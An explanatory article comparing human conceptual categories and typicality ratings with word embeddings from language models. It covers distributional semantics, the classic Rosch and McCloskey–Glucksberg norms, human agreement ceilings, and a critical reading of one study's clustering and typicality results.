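# Do language models form the same conceptual categories as people?

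## Categories, typicality and word meaning learned from text

A conceptual category is a group of things that people treat as one kind, such as birds, furniture or fruit. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text, so its information about birds and chairs comes mostly from how people write about them. Whether it has the same categories as people therefore depends partly on how much human knowledge text can convey.

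A language model may group items into the same categories as people do without capturing what psychologists call typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. A model may place robin and penguin together among the birds, well away from chair and apple, and still not represent robin as the better example of a bird. People make that distinction without effort. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of someone who hears that there is a bird in the yard and pictures something small like a robin, not an eagle or a turkey.

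### Meaning from word use

Several linguists formulated what is now called the distributional hypothesis in the 1950s, before there were programs that depended on it. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *Distributional Structure*, Zellig Harris (1954) compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" are interchangeable in almost any sentence, except those about the words themselves, such as one explaining that "oculist" is the fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of their contexts but rarely appears where people talk about having their eyes examined. Harris was interested in how often speakers produce a sentence, regardless of whether it is true, and they hardly ever produce one about a lawyer examining someone's eyes, even though it might be true on some occasion.

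From such cases, Harris proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their environments. According to a footnote, Y. Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist example, thought that nobody could establish such a correspondence. Harris himself did not think that a list of contexts could fully define a word.

In *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957) wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was *ass*, which English speakers habitually combine with *silly*. But Firth considered habitual company only one of several layers of meaning. He also wanted linguists to describe the situation in which people spoke, including who took part, what objects were present and what effect the words had. Textbooks usually cite Firth and Zellig Harris together for the same idea, a habit that Brunila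 and LaViolette (2022) re-examine in *What company do words keep?*. Firth's attention to the situation is relevant to language models because a body of text preserves the neighbouring words but loses most of the situation.

Turning the hypothesis into numbers takes little more than counting. Choose a word, look at a window of, say, four words on either side of each place where it occurs, and count which other words appear there. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give these counts from Wikipedia:

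| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per column. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries are zero.

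The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top line is the dot product, which is the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied column by column. The bottom line is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without dividing by length, common words would look similar to everything because they have large counts everywhere. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions, although raw counts cannot produce a negative value. For cherry and information, the dot product is 442 × 5 + 8 × 3,982 + 2 × 3,325 = 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For digital and information, it is 0.996.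 Cherry and strawberry score above 0.99 on these three columns because both occur near pie, although the program was given no information that both are fruit.

Later methods learn shorter vectors instead of storing counts. The best known, word2vec, trains a simple classifier to decide whether one word is likely to occur near another, such as jam near apricot. Real neighbours from the text serve as correct answers and randomly drawn words as wrong ones. A training step on this pair moves the vectors of apricot and jam closer together and pushes apricot away from the random words. After training, researchers discard the classifier's predictions and keep the vectors, which typically have between 50 and 1,000 entries. These learned vectors are called embeddings. The wider approach of representing a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs is called distributional semantics.

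A word's contexts reflect what it is associated with as well as what it resembles. Coffee and cup often occur together, for example, though a drink and a container have little in common. The balance between association and similarity depends on the size of the context window. Jurafsky and Martin cite a comparison of the nearest neighbours of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the neighbours were other fictional schools, while with a window of five they were Dumbledore and Malfoy, characters from the same books. A category such as school or bird groups things of the same kind, so an embedding that leans towards topic will blur it.

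### Embeddings inside language models

Word2vec embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. The single vector for "mouse" therefore has to cover both the rodent and the computer device. A model computes contextual embeddings from the surrounding text, so "mouse" gets different vectors in a sentence about a cat and a sentence about a screen.

Present-day language models contain both static and contextual embeddings. They first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a static embedding for each. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) describes these input embeddings as effectively the model's lexicon. A stack of processing layers then revises the vectors using information from other tokens, and every layer produces a new contextual embedding. A researcher who wants the model's vector for "robin" therefore has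 to choose a layer and, for any layer past the input, a sentence containing the word. Static embeddings are the more direct comparison with human ratings because people in rating experiments mostly see words in isolation, but contextual embeddings show what the rest of the network adds.

The layers come in two main designs, both built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. An encoder model, such as BERT, reads text in both directions, so its vector for a word can depend on the words before and after it. A decoder model, such as Llama or GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it, so in the sentence "The robin sang", its vector for "robin" does not depend on "sang". Decoders have received most of the recent investment and are far larger, which makes it hard to compare the two designs at equal size.

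Some evidence suggests that embeddings of either kind should match human judgement. Distances between word vectors reproduce people's similarity ratings, with "cord" near "string" and far from "smile". They also predict priming, in which people respond faster to "doctor" just after reading "hospital". According to OECS, these successes suggest that people also learn a significant part of word meaning from how words occur together. One objection is that a model trained only on text has no link to the things words refer to. Typicality is useful for examining this disagreement, because people's sense that robins are more typical birds than penguins may come partly from seeing robins.

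### How psychologists measure categories

The simplest measure is a membership judgement, a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether bookends are furniture. A typicality rating is a numerical answer to a question such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. Researchers can also measure typicality without a rating scale, by giving people 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they can. An item's typicality is then the share of people who name it, as Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*.

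The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people reliably rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and that these ratings predict how quickly people react to sentences such as "a robin is a bird". These differences in typicality attracted attention because they conflicted with an older view, which Rosch called Aristotelian, that a category has a short list of defining features and everything with those features belongs fully and equally. On that view, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, and the definition of a bird explains neither the ratings nor the reaction times.

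Prototype theory explains typicality effects by proposing that the mind represents a category by a summary of its members, something like an average, and judges new items by their distance from it. A robin is close to the average because it is small and flies, as most birds do, while a penguin is further away. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made the idea more measurable by asking people to list the attributes of category members. They hypothesized that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their own category and the fewest with other categories, and typicality ratings correlated strongly with the overlap.

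In exemplar theory, people store individual instances they have met instead of a summary, and an item seems typical when it resembles many of them. In an example from Smith and Medin (1981), a pet canary called Fluffy could be one of the exemplars stored for "bird", but would have no separate entry in a summary. Both theories predict that a robin will seem more typical than a penguin, since a robin is both near the average and similar to many remembered birds. Ratings of this kind therefore cannot decide between the theories, but comparing them with a language model does not require choosing one. Both theories also allow typicality to depend on experience. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a researcher stationed in Antarctica might well consider a penguin the more typical bird.

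### The three sets of human judgements

Much of the evidence on language models uses judgements that psychologists collected in the 1970s. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised these judgements for *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compares human categories with model embeddings.

The smallest set comes from a 1973 study by Rosch. It has 48 items, six in each of eight categories, with robin as a typical bird and bat as an atypical one. Rosch chose the items in advance to range widely from good to poor examples, so the spread in typicality is partly a result of that choice.

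The second set, from Rosch's *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), has 552 items in ten categories, which were chosen more systematically. Rosch began with concrete nouns that were reasonably frequent in a sample of written English and kept a category only if at least five of its members were among them. Seventeen categories passed, and Rosch dropped seven of them for reasons such as having an ambiguous name ("animal" often just means mammal) or having members that were parts of a whole, like parts of the body. The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. Their members, 50 to 60 per category, came from an earlier study in which people had named examples of each category.

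Rosch's analysis used forms from 209 psychology students, all native English speakers, who rated each item from 1, a very good example of their idea of the category, to 7, a very poor fit. The instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own. Students were also told to give a 7 to anything they thought was not a member at all, so a 7 can mean either a very poor example of the category or a non-member.

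In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) measured category membership and typicality with separate groups of people. Thirty Princeton undergraduates judged, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. Another 24 rated the same pairs for typicality. The pairs ranged from clear members (chair as furniture) through doubtful ones (bookends) to clear non-members (cucumber). The categories included weather phenomena, precious stones and sciences as well as household objects, and the candidate sciences included both chemistry and advertising. The digitised version has 449 items in 18 categories. Higher ratings mean greater typicality, the reverse of Rosch's 1975 scale, so anyone combining the two datasets has to reverse one scale.

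Together the sets hold 1,049 items, but some words are counted more than once because six categories appear in both of Rosch's studies and the later lists include the earlier items.

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) compared typicality ratings with yes/no membership judgements for the same pairs in the McCloskey and Glucksberg data. The chance of a "yes" followed typicality closely, as it would if people said yes to anything similar enough to the prototype. There were systematic exceptions, some because unfamiliarity affected an item's typicality rating and others because people associated an item with the category for reasons unrelated to membership. The second kind matters for any comparison with embeddings, since text is full of such associations.

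### Measuring categories in bits

Comparing whole groupings, as opposed to pairs of words, calls for some information theory. Take eight words: robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin, chair, sofa, table and desk. Someone picks one at random. Finding out which takes three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the candidates from eight to four to two to one. The uncertainty, or entropy, is 3 bits. In general, where p is the probability of each possibility,

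H = −Σ p log₂ p

and eight possibilities with probability 1/8 each give log₂ 8 = 3.

Now suppose the person reveals that the word names a bird. Four candidates remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the label supplied 1 bit. That reduction is the mutual information between the words and their categories: how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For N equally likely items in groups of size n, it is

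I = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

Splitting the furniture into seats (chair, sofa) and surfaces (table, desk) gives groups of four, two and two. The label then carries 3 − (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/8 = 1.5 bits. It would carry no information if all eight items were in one group, and the full 3 bits if each item had its own group. Finer categories give more information about each item but require keeping track of more labels.

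Mutual information can also compare two groupings of the same words. If people sort the eight words into birds and furniture and a model produces the same two groups, the model's group tells us the human category of every word, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each of the model's groups contains two birds and two pieces of furniture, the mutual information is zero. If the model makes one mistake and puts penguin with the furniture, its other group still contains only birds, but the furniture group now has one bird among five words. The human category is then uncertain by 0.72 bits for five of the eight words, so the mutual information drops to 1 − (5/8 × 0.72), or about 0.55 bits.

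None of these figures depends on which bird is the best example. A model could score the full bit even if its vectors placed penguin closer to bird than robin is, so agreement about groups and agreement about typicality need separate tests. "Human-like" can mean that a model sorts items into the same categories as people do, that it ranks items within a category as people do, with robin ahead of penguin and chair ahead of bookends, or that it uses its categories in reasoning as people do, for instance when it learns that robins have some property and judges whether other birds share it.

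## How far people agree about categories

To judge how closely a language model's categories match people's, researchers need a human ceiling, a measure of how well people match one another on the same task. A correlation of 0.5 between a model's ranking of birds by typicality and human ratings would be poor if any two people correlated at 0.9 with each other, but good if they correlated at 0.45. People agree closely about clear members of a category and less about borderline cases. They agree about typicality a good deal less than the published averages suggest.

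### Borderline members

McCloskey and Glucksberg had their thirty students answer the membership questions again about a month later. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on clear members and clear non-members, but they disagreed with each other and often reversed themselves on borderline items such as bookends. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers changed for borderline items. These were largely the same items that divided the group, so much of the disagreement came from people who were unsure rather than from two groups that were each certain.

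Hampton reanalysed 482 of the items and found that 324 of them, about two-thirds, had received between 5% and 95% "yes" answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg included many doubtful items on purpose, so this share is a poor guide to everyday vocabulary. It still matters to anyone who uses their data to score a model, because if people split evenly over whether bookends are furniture, a model that leaves them out has not made a mistake.

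Some disagreement follows a pattern. Hampton and Passanisi (2015), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, describe an analysis by Verheyen and Storms of how individuals sorted items in eight categories. For five of the eight, the analysis fitted the data better when it divided people into two or more groups, each with its own ordering of the items. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and another group did the reverse. If the two groups were equally large, pooling their answers would give about 60% for both darts and hiking, which doesn't match either group's judgments.

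### Barsalou on the instability of typicality

Rosch had reported very high agreement about typicality, with correlations above 0.90. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou pointed out that these figures came from splitting a large group in half and comparing the two halves' average ratings. Barsalou instead calculated the correlation between each pair of people's ratings and took the mean. According to Scott's *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (2003), this mean ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups.

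Barsalou also had people rate the same items twice. According to a 2012 summary on the blog *Academic Logbook*, their first and second ratings correlated at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more. Most of the changes were in the middle of the scale, while people who had called an item a very good or very poor example tended to repeat the rating.

Ratings also depended on point of view. Professors' ratings differed from students'. In an experiment that Scott describes, students in the United States put robins and sparrows near the top when they rated birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks when they rated them as they thought Chinese people would. Barsalou concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction", and that people assemble a concept when they need it, using whatever part of their knowledge suits the situation.

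Scott thought this went too far. "Bird from a Chinese point of view" may simply be a different concept from "bird", in which case the students had not changed their concept of a bird. Ratings can also vary more in the middle of a scale than at its ends, and later work by Barsalou found less variation between people and within each person when people ranked the items instead of rating them.

Scott then tested whether the usual procedure was producing the agreement. In most typicality studies, people see a whole list under a category name, so they could work out from the list what the researcher means by "furniture". Scott had 31 students rate 200 items from ten categories, shown one at a time on a screen in random order. Their average ratings still correlated at between 0.81 and 0.97 with Rosch's, which were collected about thirty years earlier and 3,000 miles away. But two students' ratings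 correlated at only 0.51 on average, well within Barsalou's range. Scott tested each student only once, so the experiment shows that group averages are stable but not whether each person's concept is.

Some of the disagreement seems to arise because people imagine different settings for a bare word such as "beverage". In a later experiment by Yeh and Barsalou, described in the review *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018), people judged the typicality of items in isolation. Their judgments correlated at 0.45 with each other's and at 0.81 with their own two weeks later. When the researchers specified a situation, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.88. In an earlier study by Roth and Shoben, the order of typical drinks was coffee, tea, milk for a mid-morning break but coffee, milk, tea for a truck stop.

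Dieciuc and Folstein think both sides are right about different things. In their view, long-term memory holds a slowly changing record of which features tend to occur together in the world, but what a person retrieves from it depends on the task. On this account, a single list of typicality ratings reflects both the stored record and the task, and a model could match people on one without matching them on the other.

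### Why averages are reliable when individuals differ

Rosch's 0.90 and Barsalou's 0.30 to 0.60 are compatible. Think of each person's rating as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part peculiar to that person on that day. Averaging over many people leaves the shared part alone, while the peculiar parts, which are as likely to be high as low, mostly cancel. If r is the average correlation between two people, then the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k people is

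R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.4, it gives:

| People in each group | Expected correlation between group averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A researcher can therefore get almost any level of apparent agreement by recruiting more people, provided they agree at all. Scott's students correlated at 0.51 in pairs, but at 0.90 when Scott compared one half of the group with the other.

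The averages are still useful, because they estimate the shared part of people's ratings well and predict other behaviour, such as reaction times. But a model's correlation with an average should be compared with one person's correlation with it. Under the same simple assumptions, if two people's ratings correlate at r = 0.4, one person's ratings correlate with the average of a very large group at about the square root of r, or 0.63. A model that scored 0.6 against published norms would then be doing about as well as an individual rater, though it would look poor against the group's 0.99.

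A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people might resemble their average more than it resembles any one of them, so it could reasonably score above 0.63. The reliability of the average limits how much higher it could score, because random error in the norms would lower even a perfect model's score. A score between 0.63 and that limit means that the model predicts the group better than a typical member does, but still misses something that people share.

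### Different concepts behind the same word

Some of the disagreement between people reflects consistent individual differences. Hampton and Passanisi asked students in Sicily to rate 12 items in each of six categories twice, two weeks apart. Among the 20 students analysed, the average correlation was 0.62 between a person's first and second ratings but only 0.37 between different people in the same session. If the differences between people were only careless or random answers, people would have disagreed just as much with their own earlier ratings. The figures are lower than Barsalou's partly because the researchers chose only items of moderate typicality to bring out individual differences.

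The same students also rated how important various features were to each category, and again they were more consistent with themselves than with each other. But two students who agreed unusually well about which items were typical of a category were no more likely than chance to agree about which features mattered to it. Most theories of concepts hold that people judge an item by its features, and so predict that such pairs would tend to agree about features too. The result also means that typicality ratings and feature ratings from the same people can lead to different conclusions about which people, or which items, are similar to each other.

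In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu, Piantadosi and Kidd estimated how many versions of the same concept people hold. They collected similarity and feature judgements about animals and American politicians, and used a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions in the population. People were mostly unaware of these differences and overestimated how many others shared their own version. The estimate depends on how large a difference the method counts as a new concept, so it is less certain than the finding that people's concepts differ. Still, if "penguin" has several common meanings, a model with a single vector for the word can closely match what at most some speakers mean by it.

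### Typicality among odd numbers

Even if people agreed perfectly about typicality, it would be unclear what their ratings measure. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, asked people to rate examples of categories that have exact definitions, such as odd number. People still rated some members as better examples than others, for instance 3 as a better odd number than 447, even after saying that membership in the category was all or nothing.

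Rosch's findings had counted against the view that categories like bird have sharp definitions. But if odd numbers, which are sharply defined, show the same pattern of typicality, that pattern cannot rule out such definitions. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman suggested that typicality may belong to the quick methods people use to recognise members of a category, separately from what makes something a member. Grey hair helps people recognise a grandmother, but a brown-haired woman whose daughter has a child is just as much a grandmother. Dieciuc and Folstein describe work by Lupyan in which triangles also showed the effect, with equilateral and isosceles triangles more typical than right triangles.

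Hampton accepts the point for defined categories but denies that it applies to most others. A definition settles whether 447 is odd, so prototype theory was never a theory of such concepts. For everyday categories, typicality and membership are closely related. Their correlation across the 482 items was 0.89, and the relationship remained strong among borderline items alone. This relationship could not occur with odd numbers, because everyone who understands the definition accepts 447 as readily as 3.

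People also apply rules about natural kinds, such as the rule that an animal belongs to its parents' species, less strictly than one might expect. Hampton had earlier asked people about an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

Typicality predicts membership judgements better for some categories than for others. Among items that people rated as similarly middling examples of fish, the share of people who said the item was a fish ranged from 20% to 90%. People also rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical of fish than would be expected from how often they called them fish, probably because appearance affects typicality ratings more than decisions about membership.

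Typicality is therefore reasonable but indirect evidence of how people organise everyday categories, and a model can differ from people for several reasons. A model could fail to rank 3 as a more typical odd number than 447 and still identify odd numbers correctly. Similarly, a model that ranks birds differently from people may not represent the resemblances that make robins typical, or it may lack only the habits of attention and familiarity that affect people's ratings.

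### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison reports how well people agree with each other on the same items, and by the same measure, used for the model. Figures from another study are not a substitute, because agreement depends heavily on which items the researchers chose. In Hampton and Passanisi's data, pairs of students correlated at 0.53 for vegetables but only 0.11 for sciences, where most items received high ratings and so varied little. A model that scored 0.11 on sciences would look like a failure, even though it would match a student about as well as another student did. Published norms often give only the average for each item, as Rosch's did, and these averages can't be used to calculate how well individuals agreed.

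The ceiling also varies by category. The ratings of Scott's students correlated at 0.70 for clothing and 0.22 for monsters. That is one reason to score each category separately. Another is that people rate items against the rest of the list. Hampton found that the typicality rating at which half of people accepted an item as a member differed between categories, probably because some lists contained more non-members than others. A 6 for a fish may therefore not mean the same as a 6 for a sport. Pooling categories can also inflate a model's score. If the fruits on a list happened to have higher ratings than the weapons, a model that scored every fruit above every weapon would show a positive correlation overall even if it ranked the fruits in the wrong order.

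Finally, the ratings should come from the people whose concepts the model is supposed to have. Most of the classic ratings come from American undergraduates, who often know little about the birds and trees they are rating. Dieciuc and Folstein describe a study of expert fishermen in Wisconsin in which Menominee experts considered sturgeon and trout the most typical fish, while European American experts chose game fish. Both groups went by what they valued rather than by which fish most resembled the others. Gupta and colleagues found that human typicality rankings also differ between languages. But their Portuguese ratings came from children, even though they asked the model to answer as a 35-year-old. The other four sets did not come from children, so the differences between Portuguese and the other languages could be due to age.

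## Comparing model embeddings with human categories and typicality ratings

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with people, using the 1,049 items from the three classic studies. They tested whether a model's embeddings fall into the same groups as people's categories, and whether the embeddings order the items within a category by typicality as people do. They concluded that models broadly share people's category boundaries but capture typicality poorly. Nearly every model they tested had weak typicality scores, though their calculation may understate how much information about typicality the embeddings contain. The claim about boundaries is harder to assess because the scores in the main text don't match those in the appendix.

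### From words to groups

All the models were open, so anyone can download them and read their vectors. The largest had 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most were decoders from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi, Mistral and GPT-2 families. The encoders were BERT-large, its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector, served as baselines.

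The researchers extracted a static embedding for each item and a contextual embedding from every layer. To get the contextual embeddings, they ran the model on the sentence "This is a {word}." with the item filled in. Many items consist of several tokens, so they averaged the item's token vectors. On eight of the models, they also tried seven other templates, such as "The concept of {word} is", and three other ways of combining tokens. They chose "This is a {word}." and averaging because these gave consistent results across models. The template is grammatical with "robin" but not with some category names, such as "furniture" and "clothing".

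Next, k-means split the vectors into K groups. It starts with K provisional centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats both steps until no item changes group. This makes the squared distances between items and their centres small, though different starting points can give different results. Shani and colleagues set K to the number of human categories (e.g. ten for Rosch's 1975 data), so the test assesses which items are grouped together but not the number of groups.

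They scored the groups mainly with adjusted mutual information (AMI). Plain mutual information is too generous, because even random groups carry some information about the human categories by luck, especially when the groups are small. Take Rosch's 48 items from 1973, with six in each of eight categories. A category label carries 3 bits. If someone dealt the items at random into eight groups of six, those groups would still carry about 0.91 bits about the categories on average. AMI removes this amount from both the score and the maximum:

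AMI = (mutual information − chance level) / (maximum − chance level)

The maximum is usually the average entropy of the two groupings, which is 3 bits here. If a model's groups carried 2 bits of information about the human categories, its AMI would be (2 − 0.91) / (3 − 0.91), or 0.52. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random groups average 0.

### Agreement about category boundaries

According to the main text, the mean AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of much newer models. In the 48-item example, an AMI of 0.55 would mean that the groups carry about 2.1 of the 3 bits.

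The best-layer scores are somewhat inflated because Shani and colleagues chose each model's layer using the same human categories that they then used to score it. Taking the highest score from many layers raises the result by chance, and more so for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, than for BERT-large, which has 24. But the average over all layers was also higher than the static score, which suggests that context helps.

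However, an AMI of 1 would be an odd target because the human lists deliberately include poor category members, such as bat among the birds and bandaid among the clothing. A model that grouped bandaid with medical supplies would score lower, although many people sorting the words would surely do the same. The classic studies asked people about one category at a time rather than having them sort the whole list, so there is no human AMI to compare with the models' scores.

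Ambiguous words also lower the scores, because all their senses share one static embedding. The median word in the data has two dictionary senses, but "saw" has 28 and "running" has 52. Shani and colleagues think such words are too rare to explain their results, which seems reasonable because the list is mostly concrete nouns.

### The appendix gives much lower scores

An appendix table breaks down the static AMI scores by model and dataset. Here is a selection:

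| Model | Type | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-large | encoder | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| T5-large | encoder and decoder | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | decoder | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | decoder | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | decoder | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

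These numbers can't average 0.45. No model in the full table reaches 0.30 on any dataset, and most decoders are below 0.10. The table omits a few models that might do well, including CLIP and Word2Vec, but even perfect scores from them would not raise the average to 0.45.

The same table has a column for normalised mutual information (NMI), which is mutual information divided by its maximum, with no correction for chance. NMI can't be negative because mutual information can't be, but the column contains many negative values, such as −0.06 for Llama 3 70B on Rosch's 1975 data. On that dataset, BERT-large has a higher AMI (0.27) than NMI (0.17), although subtracting the chance level should lower a score. Swapped column headings wouldn't explain these errors, because both columns contain negative values.

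The table may be left over from an early version of the preprint. That version examined only static embeddings, and its list of models omitted GPT-2, CLIP, Word2Vec and GloVe, which are also missing from the table. But this would not explain the negative NMI values, or why the static scores rose so much between versions.

The order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of their scores, since BERT-large does best in the text and has the highest average in the table. But the claim that broad categories match depends on the size of the scores. In the example with 48 items, BERT-large's 0.20 corresponds to about 1.3 bits, compared with 0.9 for random groups and 3 for a perfect match. Llama 3 70B's 0.03 is barely better than random. If the appendix is right, the static embeddings of most decoders contain little of the human grouping, at least in a form that k-means can find. The contextual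 scores could still be correct, because the table doesn't cover them. Anyone with the models and word lists could settle the matter by repeating the clustering.

### Testing typicality

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then used Spearman correlation to compare these similarities with human typicality ratings. Spearman correlation compares only how the items are ranked, so a model can score well without matching the size of the differences between ratings.

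They did this once with static embeddings and once with contextual embeddings from the layer where the model had its highest AMI. In the table, the first number in each cell is the static result and the second is the contextual result. Word2Vec and GloVe have only one layer.

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.15 |
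| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 / −0.12 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.03 |
| T5-large | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.28 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.04 / 0.04 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 / −0.11 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.05 |
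| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.11 | −0.02 / −0.03 |

With static embeddings, no decoder reached a correlation of 0.20 on either of the two larger datasets. CLIP's 0.53 is the most striking figure, but it comes from only 48 items, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. Word2Vec, which is more than a decade old and uses 300 numbers per word, did better than every transformer on the larger datasets.

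Shani and colleagues call the correlations modest but don't compare them with human agreement. Word2Vec falls somewhat below the rough standard of 0.63 for an individual rater, and the decoders fall far below it. The standard is rough partly because the agreement figures come from other lists of items, and partly because of how the researchers seem to have calculated the models' correlations.

The paper gives one correlation per dataset, and the significance marks suggest that each one pools the items from all categories. On the 552 items from 1975, a correlation of 0.084 is marked as significant and 0.082 is not, which matches the threshold for about 550 pairs. Pooling can hide a correct order within categories. Suppose people give three fruits typicality ratings of 7, 6 and 5, with 7 the most typical, and give three weapons the same ratings. A model orders both sets correctly, with cosines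 of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 for the fruits and 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 for the weapons. The rank correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 over all six items, because the model places "weapon" closer to the weapons than it places "fruit" to the fruits. Such differences are likely with real category names, which vary in how common they are and how people use them.

Using the category name as the reference point also matters. The embedding of "bird" may not be near the average of the embeddings for robin, sparrow and eagle, where prototype theory would put the most typical birds, because people use "bird" when they don't know or care which bird it is. The captions of the typicality tables describe the measure as an item's similarity to its group's centre, but the main text describes it as similarity to the category name. These two measures could give different results. *Beyond a Bag of Features*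 (2026) revisits the comparison using a measure other than cosine similarity.

### The direction of the human ratings

The captions also state that higher human scores mean less typical items, while higher cosines mean more central ones. If that were true, a model that agreed with people would have a negative correlation, and Word2Vec's correlation of 0.44 would mean that it tended to place atypical birds like penguins closer to "bird" than typical ones like robins.

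The captions are probably wrong. Rosch's 1975 scale runs in the opposite direction to McCloskey and Glucksberg's. If the researchers had used both scales as published, any model that agreed with people would have had a negative correlation on one dataset and a positive one on the other. CLIP, Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT-large all have clearly positive static correlations on both. It is much more likely that the researchers reversed Rosch's scale first than that four models agreed with people on one dataset and systematically disagreed on the other.

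Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) define the score in their released dataset, *human-concepts*, as the "human-rated typicality of the item for its category" but don't state whether a higher score means more or less typical. They also call the scores "typicality rankings", and a ranking usually gives the best example the lowest number. Before using the data, a researcher should check whether robin scores higher or lower than penguin in each of the three original studies.

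### Why the best clusters can come with worse typicality

Using the layer that sorted items best into categories weakened the correlation with human typicality ratings for CLIP and BERT-large on all three datasets. On the 1973 items, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.13 for CLIP and from 0.38 to slightly below zero for BERT-large.

Across all the models the pattern is weaker. Of the 30 transformers that appear in both typicality tables, 21 had a lower correlation at their best clustering layer than in their static embeddings on the 1973 items. The same was true of 18 on McCloskey and Glucksberg's items and only 15 on Rosch's 1975 items, the largest set. Many decoders had static correlations near zero, which left little room for them to fall. Some models improved on some datasets. T5-large did so on McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, and Phi 2, a small Microsoft decoder, rose from −0.06 to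 0.33 on the 1973 items.

The researchers chose the layer with the highest AMI, which probably explains part of the drop. A layer can get a high AMI by separating birds from furniture, regardless of how the birds differ from one another. If a layer placed every bird at almost the same point, k-means would group the birds perfectly, but the difference between robin and penguin would be tiny, and which was closer to "bird" would depend on whatever else happened to be in the vectors. Choosing by AMI favours layers of this kind.

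Context could also add information unrelated to typicality. A decoder's later-layer vectors help it predict the next token, so the vector for "robin" in "This is a robin." partly reflects what is likely to follow. The category names appear in the same sentence template, which produces the ungrammatical "This is a furniture", so some category vectors may be poor reference points. Measuring typicality at every layer and with several sentences would help separate these explanations from a real loss of typicality information.

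### Encoders and decoders

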